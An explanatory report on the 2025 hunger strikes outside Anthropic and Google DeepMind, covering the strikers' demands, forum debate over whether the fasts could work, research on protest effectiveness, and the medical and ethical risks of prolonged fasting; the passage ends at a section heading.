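# The AI safety community's debate over the 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

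## The hunger strikes of September 2025 and what the strikers demanded

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike and called for an end to the race to build ever more powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind's in London. Both companies were working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. The strikers feared that AGI would lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, and that nobody would be able to control it.

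Many people in the AI industry share some version of that fear. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, both signed a public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the strikers quoted it to them.

Much of the argument about the fasts took place on LessWrong and the EA Forum, among people who already believed AI was dangerous. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, which began with an interest in clear reasoning and has worried about AI for most of its existence. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many readers of both work in AI safety, and some work at the labs. In LessWrong's 2023 reader census, about 16 percent of those who gave a profession worked in AI or studied it. The people who run LessWrong think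 its ideas have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, though they made that estimate while asking for donations.

### The three fasts

Reichstadter was 45 and had owned a jewellery business in Florida. In April 2022 he had fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. Zhou's *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (2025) dates his move to San Francisco to 2022. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) dates it to 2024, which fits better with the rest of his history there.

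Accounts of his fast date its start to 31 August, 1 September or 2 September, and much of the disagreement is over what counts as the start. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he ate chicken and pasta for dinner on 31 August and then took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. The same article reports that he set up a folding chair outside Anthropic on 1 September. But it also reports that he gave the lobby's security guard a letter for Amodei on the first day of the protest, and he told Zhou that he delivered the letter on 2 September. Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*, a digest of a local news report, gives Tuesday 9 September as the eighth day, which also suggests a 2 September start. That count is weak evidence by itself, because it would also fit the number of completed days since his last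 dinner. The fast probably began on the evening of 31 August and the vigil on 2 September. Monday 1 September was Labor Day, a public holiday, when few people were likely to be at the office.

Trazzi followed within the week. He was 29, came from Saint-Cloud in France and had worked as an AI safety researcher, according to Business Insider's as-told-to essay *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025). He worried that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the newest from OpenAI and Google, were close to having dangerous capabilities. He announced the fast on X, saying he was outside DeepMind in support of Reichstadter, and Remmelt (2025) copied the announcement to LessWrong on 6 September in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that nobody had coordinated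 the protests in advance.

Trazzi's fast was the shortest. On Thursday 11 September, less than a week after his announcement, he wrote on X that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors.

Sheremet had flown in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. The San Francisco Standard describes the two London fasts as starting together, but Sheremet said in his own statement that he was joining a strike already under way, so he may have begun slightly later. He was the only one of the three strikers to announce a length in advance, which was one to three weeks unless Google acted. He continued after Trazzi stopped. On 13 September, Reichstadter, who had more experience of fasting, coached him by video call on what to take.

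Reichstadter set no limit on his fast and said he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him. He was still fasting on day 16, by which time he had gone longer than in his 2022 climate fast.

### Stop AI and PauseAI

Reichstadter's history with two protest groups shaped how people on the forums received him. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI, the older and larger of the two, in Utrecht in May 2023. Its members want governments to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until someone can show how to build them safely, and they propose an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. They hold legal demonstrations, for example outside OpenAI's offices and at government summits on AI.

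Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI, wanted to go further, and started Stop AI in 2024. According to PauseAI, as reported in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, its leaders would not let the pair carry out illegal direct action. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, said of the pair in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), "I kicked them out." In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The court case was still running when he began his fast.

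The groups also differ in what they want. PauseAI objects to building superintelligence before anyone knows how to do it safely, while Stop AI holds that the technology is too dangerous ever to build. A good enough safety result could in principle satisfy a PauseAI member but not Stop AI. The difference may be small for a company deciding what to do next year, since both groups want it to stop now. It matters more for allies, because many people in AI safety hope that superintelligence, done carefully, will eventually do a great deal of good, and they can join a campaign for a pause much more comfortably than one for a permanent ban.

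UnHerd reports that Reichstadter left Stop AI amid internal disputes in August 2025, just before he began his fast outside Anthropic, so the fast was not straightforwardly a Stop AI action. But he kept ties with the group. During the fast he explained its principles to an interviewer and sent viewers to its website, and Trazzi, writing on LessWrong, assumed he was still a member.

### The two demands

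In his public statement, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop immediately, repair the harm they had already done, do everything in their power to end the race, and make sure the public understood the danger. He also urged everyone else who believed in the risk to "act as if this emergency is real." By mid-September he was giving The San Francisco Standard a shorter list of demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives through AI development, that it use its resources to bring about an international halt, and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

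The last demand was a fallback. In the letter he left with the guard, Reichstadter asked Amodei to stop the work or, if he would not, to meet him in person and justify it. He told Wilkins the same thing. So although he asked Anthropic to end its core business, a meeting with Amodei would have been enough to end the fast.

Trazzi opened in similar terms, calling on everyone at DeepMind to do what they could to stop the race. He then asked Hassabis to commit to a conditional pause by saying publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Sheremet repeated the request almost word for word.

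Press coverage tended to blur the difference between Trazzi's and Reichstadter's demands. The San Francisco Standard reported that Trazzi, like Reichstadter, was asking for a halt if other companies also paused, but Reichstadter had set no such condition. Business Insider reported that Trazzi was urging Hassabis to halt new model releases, but left out the condition.

The condition makes an enormous difference to the price. Suppose Anthropic had done as Reichstadter asked. It had just raised some $13 billion from investors to develop its models further, and it would have had to tell them that the development was over. Customers would have moved to competitors, and so, presumably, would many of the staff. OpenAI, Google and the rest could have carried on, so Anthropic would have borne nearly the whole cost of stopping while the race continued without it. (Reichstadter would answer that a leading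 company quitting on grounds of conscience might shake the others, and that a company has no right to endanger people whatever its rivals do.)

The statement Trazzi wanted from Hassabis would have committed DeepMind to stop only if every other major company agreed to do the same. If even one refused, which was far more likely, DeepMind could have carried on as before. If they all agreed, DeepMind would have lost no ground to its competitors, because they would have stopped too. Hassabis would still have been conceding in public that a general halt would be a good thing, and reporters would have put the same question to every other chief executive. That would have hurt a company selling AI, but far less than closing a research programme. Forum users argued at length over whether such a small commitment was worth a hunger strike.

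### Why Anthropic

Anthropic seemed an odd first target for a protest against recklessness. Amodei and other former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021, and it has since presented itself as the company that takes safety most seriously. Trazzi addressed this objection on LessWrong before his own fast, in a comment that Remmelt later linked for readers of the second announcement. He agreed that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company and gave five reasons for choosing it anyway.

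The first reason was practical. Stop AI had already targeted OpenAI, where protesters had chained themselves up and got into trouble for it, and Trazzi expected that a hunger striker would be thrown out sooner there.

The second was Anthropic's staff, many of whom care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments inside the company that he would not start elsewhere. Trazzi pointed to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He believed the two main pressures on Anthropic over the bill had come from Amazon, a major investor, and from safety-minded employees. He thought that if security guards removed Reichstadter, it would cause more debate at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Reichstadter seems to have had similar hopes. On the video call he told Sheremet the story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham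 can find ten righteous people there, and said he wanted to see whether Anthropic had ten people of integrity.

The third reason was that Amodei would look inconsistent if his company acted against someone protesting about AI risks, because he had said on a podcast that he had done more than any other head of an AI lab to speak publicly about them. Trazzi therefore thought, as his fourth reason, that Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting with Anthropic's leaders than with OpenAI's. The fifth was that a strike at one lab would probably set off strikes at others.

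Most of this reasoning is about which company is most likely to respond, and only secondarily about which is most to blame. That is sensible if the aim is to get a response, but it has the awkward effect of directing protests at the company that talks most about the danger rather than at one that says nothing.

The prediction that the hunger strikes would spread was the most accurate of the five, and Trazzi fulfilled it himself by beginning a fast a few days later. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that another fast followed in India, and that by 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, had reached the tenth day of a new one outside Anthropic. The prediction about a meeting was less accurate.

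### How the companies responded

Nearly two weeks into Reichstadter's fast, Anthropic had not publicly responded to it, and Amodei had not agreed to see him. The company's general position had always been that it does safety research alongside its commercial work. It does not seem to have tried to remove him. He was still on Howard Street in the third week, so the confrontation with security that Trazzi had imagined, and the staff argument it might have provoked, had not happened by then.

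Hassabis was silent too. During the strikes, one LessWrong commenter wrote that people were going hungry and the chief executives hadn't even commented, which the commenter considered at least some evidence of a lack of empathy. Silence is also an obvious choice for a company that wants less coverage of a hunger striker, and replying to one striker might have seemed likely to encourage others.

By Trazzi's account, individual employees were friendlier. During his fast, he wrote that people from Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped on the street to offer support. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, a post announcing his documentary about the protest, Trazzi (2026) added that DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. He did not say how many did so or how.

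## September 2025: could a hunger strike work?

In the first days of the London fast, Mikhail Samin argued on LessWrong that the hunger strikes would not work. He shared the strikers' fear that AI will kill everyone by default, and he had nothing against protest as such. He had once risked a long prison sentence himself, and had given some thought to when he would go on hunger strike in a cell. He wrote that he respected the strikers' courage and wished they had not started. Much of the detailed argument about whether the fasts could achieve anything took place in the comments under his post. (Few posts about the strikes on X by well-known AI safety figures can be dated and verified, so the forums are the better record.)

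### Samin's case and Trazzi's reply

Samin thought a hunger strike could be extremely powerful if the demand is just, the target must either give in or look like a villain, the strategy is wise, and a group supports the striker. He didn't think these strikes met those conditions. In his view, AI companies would not give up their main work just because a few outsiders had stopped eating, and the public would not turn on them for refusing, because most people did not yet believe that AI development had to stop. He added that the American media rarely give hunger strikes much coverage, and that any coverage might make the strikers' views look more fringe.

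His second condition is close to what researchers who study protest call a "dilemma action", an act of civil disobedience that leaves the opponent without a comfortable response. McClennen, Popovic and Wright (2022) study these actions in *Dilemma Actions Boost Nonviolent Campaign Success*, starting from the fact that fewer than 40 percent of nonviolent mass campaigns since the early twentieth century have succeeded. A fast outside an office is a dilemma action only if the company is uncomfortable ignoring it, and a company can easily ignore a fast when most people have never heard of the demand.

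Samin's harshest charge was that the strikers were "vibe-protesting". In his view, they felt powerless and believed awful people were about to kill everyone, so they chose an action that seemed to fit the situation. He thought they lacked a theory of change, an account of how the action would achieve its goal. He had talked to Reichstadter before the fast and got the impression that Reichstadter was fasting because it was the proper thing to do in an emergency. Reichstadter might not have minded that description. Someone can have a reason to fast that doesn't depend on the fast working, but that doesn't answer Samin's question about how the fast would achieve its goal.

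Trazzi replied from outside DeepMind's office. He said that most of the criticism fitted Reichstadter's strike better than his own, and Samin agreed. Trazzi was asking Hassabis only for the conditional pause, which he thought DeepMind might accept given what Hassabis had said about safety. On the American media, he said that he was in Britain, that Business Insider had already run two pieces, and that he had given three interviews in the previous 24 hours. He said he didn't feel powerless and had found it empowering to say openly what he thought DeepMind should do. He added that he had thought a lot about why the fast would do good, and invited Samin to come and discuss it.

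Trazzi then defended Reichstadter, arguing that even if Reichstadter had acted recklessly and on vibes, people should judge his fast by its consequences, which included the strike in London. But the London strike counts in favour of Reichstadter's fast only if it did some good, which was the point in dispute.

Samin had also told readers to think about their theory of change for more than five minutes before risking their lives. Some took this as an insult to the strikers, and one cited Trazzi's comment on why Anthropic was the right target as proof that Trazzi had done so. Samin said he had meant the advice for future protesters, but he maintained that neither man had thought carefully enough and called Trazzi's reasons obvious and superficial.

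Samin said he would change his mind somewhat if any of the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. This was a fairly generous test, since it required no concession from either company. Trazzi thought it was too early to judge and suggested looking back at the end of the year. Samin agreed but asked him to post some predictions first, and another user scheduled an email to remind them both on 20 December.

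### The empty threat

A hunger strike might work by forcing the target to give in or by drawing public attention to the cause, and each needs a separate argument. One commenter had told Trazzi in person, before he started, that trying to force DeepMind to give in would fail. The commenter argued that DeepMind should ignore him if he was not willing to die, and should still ignore the demand if he did die, though the world would then lose someone who could have done more good alive. The commenter didn't expect Trazzi to starve himself to serious harm, which made the threat empty.

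According to this commenter, Trazzi answered roughly that if he did it, other people might too. Sheremet did, but his fast was capped at three weeks, so he was not threatening to die either. A second commenter thought recruiting others made matters worse, because recruits who wouldn't die would add no pressure and those who would die would be taking a bigger risk than the person who recruited them. This commenter thought even a dozen people ready to die on DeepMind's steps would probably fail, because the government would intervene or the public would dismiss them as mad.

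The history of hunger strikes looks more encouraging. *Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) used reports from the New York Times and two other news sources to study hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004. It found that the strikes were typically small and brief, and relatively successful against states. A hunger strike can therefore succeed with few participants, but press reports probably overstate how often the tactic works, because the New York Times seldom covers a strike that collapses after two days.

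Most hunger strikers, however, have been prisoners. A government holding a starving prisoner has to force-feed him, release him or let him die. In 1913 the British government gave itself another option with the "Cat and Mouse" Act, which let it release starving prisoners and rearrest them once they had recovered. *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, a research outline that uses game theory to analyse these contests, notes that one side or the other backed down in the vast majority of cases. Anthropic and DeepMind had nobody in custody, so they could leave the strikers on the pavement, and many people would blame a striker himself if he collapsed.

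The prospect of death also seems to be a large part of why hunger strikes work. Scanlan told The Nation's *Starving for Justice* (2013) that no target wants a martyr, and that targets typically make concessions once a protest gets that far. The same article describes Kostas Sakkas, an anarchist whom Greece had jailed for two and a half years without trial. The government agreed to bail him more than a month into his fast, after thousands had marched for him and two days after a doctor reported that he was in the final stage of life.

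On this reasoning, if any of the three fasts put real pressure on a company, it was probably Reichstadter's, because it was open-ended. Samin admitted he was unsure what Reichstadter would do if Anthropic never gave in.

*Achieving justice by starvation*, a statistical thesis on hunger strikes reported in the media, found that coalition governments are more willing to grant concessions and that strikers have slightly better chances in non-democracies. It also found that states learn from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. These findings about governments apply only loosely to a technology company.

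Samin was willing to bet that people who understand how movements succeed would agree with him. Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals*, a 2013 guide for activists, comes close to agreeing. It describes how commoners in pre-Christian Ireland could fast on the doorstep of a debtor of higher rank, who was disgraced if he did not pay and responsible if they died. Reichstadter's vigil outside Anthropic looked much like this practice, which the guide says depends on a culture that understands it. The guide warns that fasting on the doorstep of an American chief executive with no connection to the practice will probably end in jail or death and win nothing. It recommends hunger strikes only within long, well-planned campaigns that have both a wide network of supporters and people willing to fast to the death.

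Some of the guide's historical evidence is more favorable to the strikers. None of Gandhi's 17 fasts lasted more than 21 days, and they had great impact, though he had a mass following before he began fasting. According to the guide, hunger strikes are also stronger when they take place where the wrong is being done. By that standard, the strikers chose suitable locations, outside the offices of the companies they were protesting.

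### Casting executives as villains

If a hunger strike works by shaming its target, it has to make the target look shameful. Trazzi said he had never framed Hassabis as a villain, and Samin replied that in that case a hunger strike was the wrong tool. Another reader asked whether any protest could avoid casting its target as a villain when the accusation was causing human extinction. The reply was that most protests attack a decision, whereas a hunger strike makes a particular person look evil for letting someone suffer or die.

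Gandhi made a similar distinction. He regarded the prison hunger strikes of the suffragettes and Irish republicans as close to blackmail, and thought of his own fasts as attempts to persuade fellow Indians. As Trazzi described it, his protest was more like Gandhi's fasts, because he was appealing to views that Hassabis had already expressed. But a passer-by who saw a man on hunger strike outside a company's office would probably have thought it closer to blackmail.

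One commenter saw nothing wrong with casting the heads of AI companies as villains. The commenter argued that they were pursuing short-term status and profit and believing whatever was comfortable, when they had a duty to check seriously whether they were building something that would kill everyone. The commenter thought this was less true of Hassabis and Amodei than of most, but still true. Samin did not object to calling people evil either, but he argued that a hunger strike gives the public hardly any evidence that an executive has neglected that duty. This seems right, because a fast can show that an executive is unmoved by a hungry man outside, but not whether he has studied the risks properly.

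Another suggestion was that the strikers needed only one chief executive to respond, because the others would then look worse for staying silent. Samin doubted it and offered to bet. He conceded that a statement from Hassabis might lead a journalist to question Amodei, who could then no longer plausibly deny knowing about the strike.

### The merits of the conditional pause

Samin thought the conditional pause was close to worthless as a commitment. He considered the other major companies extremely unlikely to agree to stop unless the American government made them, and if governments did force everyone to stop, DeepMind would have to comply regardless of what it had promised. He granted that a statement from Hassabis would help by making Hassabis's position public. But he would rather have asked Hassabis to tell the government to stop every company, including DeepMind, perhaps on condition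 that China did the same.

A commenter who was otherwise sceptical of the strikes replied that this was what made the demand clever. DeepMind would give up little by accepting it, they argued, and acceptance would be a major publicity win for people campaigning for a pause.

The two sides largely agree about the facts. Suppose five major companies each promise to halt if the other four agree. The halt takes effect only when the fifth company promises. The burden therefore falls on whichever company agrees last, and Samin was in effect predicting that nobody would volunteer to be last. That is a good reason to expect no halt, but a weaker reason to think the first promise useless, because each promise leaves the remaining companies with fewer excuses.

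A third commenter, who took no side on the fasts themselves, wanted campaigners to use the demand to make companies say why they reject a pause. A company may believe that pausing would do harm even if everyone did it, or it may only be afraid of pausing alone. A company that gives the second reason has in effect admitted that it would accept a general halt, and campaigners could take that admission to governments.

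If a statement was the most the strikers could hope for, Samin's version was more useful, since only governments could enforce a halt. It would also have been harder to get, because a government might agree to a company's public request to shut down its research. Trazzi's version was easier to grant and so more awkward to refuse, which is what a dilemma action needs. The conditional pause looks like the best-designed part of the London protest, but refusing it would be awkward for Hassabis only if enough people knew he had been asked.

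### Attention without an argument

One commenter on the EA Forum ruled out any chance that a hunger strike would force Anthropic to give in. The commenter accepted that a hunger strike can be a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because faking it would take too great a sacrifice, and that such a signal can lead other people to reconsider their beliefs. But the commenter argued that AI safety was not about to become a major public issue, that Anthropic was not even the most famous company to accuse, and that nearly all the attention would come from rationalists and effective altruists who were already open to the message. The commenter also suggested, admitting this was cynical, that the hidden purpose might be to prove loyalty to other AI safety radicals.

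Defenders of the strikes were more hopeful. One argued on LessWrong that the risk of human extinction from AI had to enter the Overton window, the range of views the public considers acceptable to discuss, and that hunger strikes might help. This defender added that other people could continue working on research and policy, and that while so few were protesting this way, each extra protester might matter a great deal. Another commenter noted that the London fast already had some coverage by its second day, and thought that if it went viral, it would reduce the risk more than most safety researchers do in a career.

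Samin replied that a hunger strike sends the wrong message. It shows people that someone is very frightened of AI, but they need to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why. He also thought attention was a poor goal, because lunatics and crackpots get it too. He wanted the people worried about AI to rely instead on what he saw as their sound arguments and correct predictions.

How persuasive a hunger strike is depends on what the audience doubts. Some people suspect that talk of AI catastrophe is a sales pitch, and an unpaid protester who refuses food is some evidence against that. Others think the fear is sincere but mistaken, and a hunger strike gives them no evidence that the fear is correct.

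The early American coverage did convey more than fear. On the third day of Reichstadter's fast, Futurism quoted his claims that AI was already doing serious harm and that experts were warning of worse. This was quick for coverage of an American hunger strike. In 2013 Andres Conteris had himself fed through a nasal tube outside the White House on the 61st day of a fast in support of Guantánamo prisoners, and according to Waging Nonviolence even that got little national coverage. A supporter had posted the statement Futurism quoted to LessWrong as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*. It appeals to expert warnings but doesn't explain why the experts think AI could escape human control, so reporters who relied on it had no such explanation to pass on.

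The message could become unclear even among Reichstadter's own supporters. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, joined him outside Anthropic in the second week and told The San Francisco Standard that she might begin her own fast. She had become worried about AI about three months earlier, after meeting him and other activists at a protest over immigration policy. She called the threat horrible, and the concerns the paper reported were lost jobs, data privacy and data centres' energy use. These are reasonable worries, but LessWrong users wanted the public to hear about a different one.

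The fasts also drew attention inside DeepMind. Trazzi wrote on X that he had talked to two sympathetic employees and to David Silver, who led the company's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and was vaguely sympathetic too. One commenter said this was more than they had expected and thought better of the strike because of it. Samin doubted that anyone at DeepMind had changed their mind. He said some people there were already more pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and perhaps the best known of those who predict an AI catastrophe, and went to work anyway. But he conceded that the strike might get them talking to their colleagues.

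The commenter who had warned Trazzi about empty threats agreed that the fast had more or less worked as a publicity stunt, but worried that it was shifting the public image of AI protest towards Stop AI.

### What research on protest can add

Some forum users thought the critics were too sure of themselves. One had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 percent confident that they work. This commenter was undecided about hunger strikes and warned that they might be too different for the evidence to apply, but thought people's intuitions about protest were often badly wrong. At one point the comment had seven votes of agreement on the EA Forum and none against, so there may have been fewer pessimists there than the discussion suggested.

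The review, *Do protests work*, uses only natural experiments, in which chance roughly replaces the random assignment of a trial. Most of them rely on rain. Bad weather keeps protesters at home, so if places with unexpected rain on the day of a protest later vote differently from places that stayed dry, the protest probably caused the difference. Counties where it rained on the 2009 Tea Party protests later gave the Republicans fewer votes, by about one percent of the population. Rain on 627 other dates almost never had such a large apparent effect, which makes coincidence unlikely. A similar study found that the 2017 Women's March, which one LessWrong commenter had listed among recent protests that achieved nothing, raised women candidates' share of the vote the following year by about 2.5 percentage points.

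The combined studies of nonviolent protests showed a shift of about 1.6 percentage points in vote share. To test how much unpublished failures could change the result, the reviewer added hypothetical studies that found no effect, and the estimate fell to 0.8 points. The combined effect on public support for the protesters' goals, which is closer to what the hunger strikers wanted, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The reviewer had donated to PauseAI's American branch and openly hoped to find that protests work.

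All of these protests were large, nationwide and American. According to the review, their aims can't have been far outside the Overton window, since so many people turned up, and protests for more radical aims might be more likely to backfire. The hunger strikes involved three people, and their defenders hoped they would bring the subject into the Overton window. Even if the 90 percent figure is correct, it is very weak evidence about Reichstadter's strike.

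Another commenter recommended the work of Social Change Lab, a research group with ties to effective altruism. Its 2022 report drew on literature reviews, opinion polls, interviews with experts and policymakers, and a case study of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. It found that protest movements had moved votes by about 1 to 6 percentage points and public opinion by 2 to 10 percent. But the researchers chose unusually influential movements, mostly with at least 1,000 active participants, to learn what protest can achieve at its best. They think most protest movements have little success.

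A critic commented on *Protest movements*, the EA Forum post that presented the report, objecting that the report graded evidence by counting favourable studies. With enough studies, even a useless tactic will get some favourable results by chance. James Ozden of Social Change Lab replied that the group had counted unfavourable studies too. Of the five sound studies it found on voting, four showed clear benefits and the fifth showed benefits in some settings. *Do protests work* applies stricter standards, under which only one of those five, the Tea Party study, gives good evidence that nonviolent protest changes votes. It still endorses the report's main conclusions, partly because of two studies that Social Change Lab had not covered.

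The group's work on why some protests succeed is more directly relevant to a hunger strike. In *What makes a protest movement successful*, Ozden and Glover found a large body of evidence that nonviolence and high turnout help, but very little evidence that having committed protesters who attend regularly does. A three-person hunger strike is about as high in commitment and as low in turnout as a protest can be. Ozden's *How effective are protests* also cites a study in which a protest's size and the unity of its message had the most influence on Belgian politicians' opinions. The public cares more about whether protesters seem worthy, so a peaceful hunger striker has a better chance of persuading passers-by than of persuading ministers.

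Ozden also describes what researchers call the activist's dilemma. Extreme protests are more likely to get into the news, but in one set of experiments they reduced support for the cause, even when they were nonviolent. The protests in those experiments included breaking into an animal-testing laboratory. Another experiment found that disruptive climate protests slightly increased support. Neither study tested a hunger strike, which the public might forgive more easily because it harms only the striker.

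## September and October 2025: health, risk to life and imitation

Samin feared for the strikers as well as their cause. He asked them not to risk their lives and wrote that the movement did not need martyrs. One person who defended the strikes against his criticism agreed that nobody should risk their life for this, but didn't get the impression that the strikers were doing so. The risk to their lives depended mostly on how long they fasted.

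### What weeks without food do to the body

*Hunger strike among detainees* (Gétaz, Rieder and colleagues, 2012) describes the effects of starvation for doctors who treat prisoners. The body uses up its stored carbohydrate in two or three days, makes sugar from protein for a few more days, and then runs mainly on fat. Even the brain can use energy from fat, which is why a person of normal weight can survive for two months or a little longer. Once the fat is gone, the body breaks down its own protein at a catastrophic rate, but other complications usually come first. Serious complications and deaths mostly occur from about the fortieth day, though some come early and without warning.

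The British Department of Health's *Guidelines for the clinical management of people refusing food* (2009) give a similar timescale. People who start out well nourished and drink enough are usually at little risk of dying for at least six to eight weeks. But their muscle strength and resistance to infection fall measurably within three days, and a severely ill person can die within three weeks. The usual cause of death is infection or organ failure. Both documents also assume regular checks by doctors, which are easier to arrange in a prison than at a street protest.

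Fasting can also cause amnesia, delusions and psychotic episodes, and can badly impair a person's ability to make decisions, according to *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany. The few studies of long-term effects mention kidney failure, post-traumatic stress and lasting brain damage from a lack of vitamin B1. *Wernicke's Encephalopathy Following 40 Days of Water‐Only Fasting*, a case report on the acute form of that brain disorder, states that the body's reserves of the vitamin last only 18 days. It found just two earlier reports of the disorder after water-only fasting.

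Eating again after a fast can also be dangerous. During a long fast the cells run short of minerals such as phosphate, though the level in the blood may still look normal. Food raises insulin, which makes the cells take up minerals from the blood, and the sudden drop in blood levels can disturb or stop the heartbeat. This condition, called refeeding syndrome, usually appears within four days of the first food. Gétaz and colleagues list ending a fast of more than two weeks as one reason to admit someone to hospital. The Department of Health sees some risk after only a few days without food.

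The danger seems manageable under medical supervision. *Management of patients during hunger strike and refeeding phase* (2014) reviewed 37 hunger strikes by prisoners admitted to a secure hospital ward. In the 30 cases where the patient started eating again there, 12 had abnormal mineral levels, one had swollen ankles from moderate refeeding syndrome, and nobody died. These results are weak evidence about the risk to a protester who starts eating again at home without supervision.

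Trazzi fasted for just under a week. By then a healthy adult is weaker and more prone to infection, but is very unlikely to die of hunger. Sheremet stopped after 16 days, according to *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*, an Indian news report from ThePrint. Death is still unlikely at two weeks, but by then ending the fast has become a medical problem. Reichstadter was on day 23 when the same report came out. At four weeks, a person is still short of the fortieth day but is much less able to withstand an infection or an undiagnosed illness. Because Reichstadter's fast was open-ended, it was the only one of the three likely to reach the period in which hunger strikers die.

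### What the strikers said about the danger

Trazzi told Samin that he was watching his health and that some medics at King's Cross, near DeepMind's office, were willing to come quickly if anything extreme happened. He thought the strikes were relatively safe given how short they had been so far, though he was open to being shown otherwise. Samin hoped Trazzi would not be proved wrong and asked how long he planned to go on.

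Trazzi then fainted, and two doctors recommended that he stop. The San Francisco Standard reported no diagnosis. Dizziness and low blood pressure are common during a fast, so the faint doesn't show that he was close to lasting harm, but it does suggest that "relatively safe" was a little optimistic. He took the doctors' advice immediately, as someone who never meant to die would, which supports the commenter who thought the strikers weren't gambling with their lives.

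Reichstadter is harder to classify. Gétaz and colleagues divide hunger strikers into people who fast for publicity and don't intend to damage their health permanently, and people who won't back down until they get what they want. Reichstadter's vow to fast until Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met him puts him in the second group. If he kept it, the length of the fast depended on Amodei, who was ignoring him. But he also told The San Francisco Standard that he would be there "as long as I can", which left him some room to stop. In an interview on day 16 he described the fast as a duty, saying he couldn't live with himself if he let society sleepwalk into disaster.

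### Whether to accept death for a small chance

One LessWrong commenter thought Samin was wrong to plead with people not to risk their lives. The commenter was willing to die to prevent human extinction, or even to reduce its risk by a fairly small percentage, and called the maths trivial. They agreed that there are strong moral rules against risking other people's lives without their consent, but thought those rules mostly don't apply to risking your own. Medical ethics, for example, treats a researcher who experiments on himself differently from one who experiments on patients.

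The maths looks trivial in a simple example. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that extinction would kill them all. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 8 billion would then save one life on average, which equals the loss if the striker dies. Lowering it by one in a million would save 8,000. Anyone who also counts future generations would consider an even smaller reduction worth the striker's life.

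Samin could accept this arithmetic, and said he too would give his life for some small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. The dispute is over whether the fast lowers the risk. If it makes fear of AI look like a crank's obsession, it might raise the chance of extinction by one in a million, and the same calculation then gives an expected loss of 8,000 lives. The calculation doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the fast raises or lowers the risk, and it leaves out what the striker would have done with the rest of his life. Samin thought people could do far more for the cause if they ate, slept and thought clearly, so a death would have to achieve more than decades of ordinary work.

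His main argument was that most people who think they face a choice between their life and a chance of saving the world are wrong, so the bar for acting on that belief should be very high. He wanted the community to presume that anyone who decides to sacrifice themselves has made a mistake, especially when others who share their values think the sacrifice won't work. He made an exception for emergencies that leave no time to think, but someone planning a hunger strike has plenty of time.

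Another commenter wanted a firmer rule against sacrificing your own life. The commenter argued that moral rules are useful because they protect people from repeating the same miscalculations, and that enough people have martyred themselves uselessly to justify this one. The commenter added that suicidal people might convince themselves that their death would reduce the risk from AI when they should be getting help, and expected that only they would really be in danger from a plan that ended in their own death.

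Reyes (1998), a doctor with the International Committee of the Red Cross, rejects the common claim that a hunger strike amounts to suicide in *Medical and Ethical Aspects of Hunger Strikes in Custody*. Reyes counts a fast as a hunger strike only if the person is mentally competent, chooses it freely and has a specific purpose. Someone who stops eating out of extreme depression is not a hunger striker, whatever they call themselves. By this definition Trazzi was plainly not suicidal, and nothing Reichstadter said in public suggests that he was. But the commenter was worried about readers, to whom the definition is much harder to apply. Reyes admits that even a doctor who can talk to the prisoner alone can find it very hard to tell where protest ends and depression begins, and a forum has no way to assess its readers like that.

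The discussion then turned to Thich Quang Duc, the Buddhist monk who burned himself to death in Saigon in 1963 to protest the South Vietnamese government's persecution of Buddhists. A user quoted long passages from an essay by Michael Nielsen, which credits the monk's death with changing opinion around the world and helping to end American support for the government.

Quang Duc's case is a poor guide to the hunger strikes. He acted with his community's approval and as part of its plan, after petitions, fasts and street protests had failed. Government forces had recently killed nine unarmed Buddhists, so the grievance needed little explanation. The AI strikers were trying to convince people of a danger that hadn't arrived, and some of their natural allies were asking them to stop. Hunger strikers can also stop at any time, as Trazzi did.

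The essay itself contains the strongest evidence for the other side. The sociologist Michael Biggs counted more than 500 similar protest deaths and attempts over the next four decades, and Quang Duc seems to have inspired most or all of them. More than 200 were in India, over a plan to reserve university places for lower castes. Nielsen thought many of the 500 were pointless or even evil. The commenter who wanted a rule against sacrifice said that reading the passages hadn't changed their mind much.

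### Complaints about imitation

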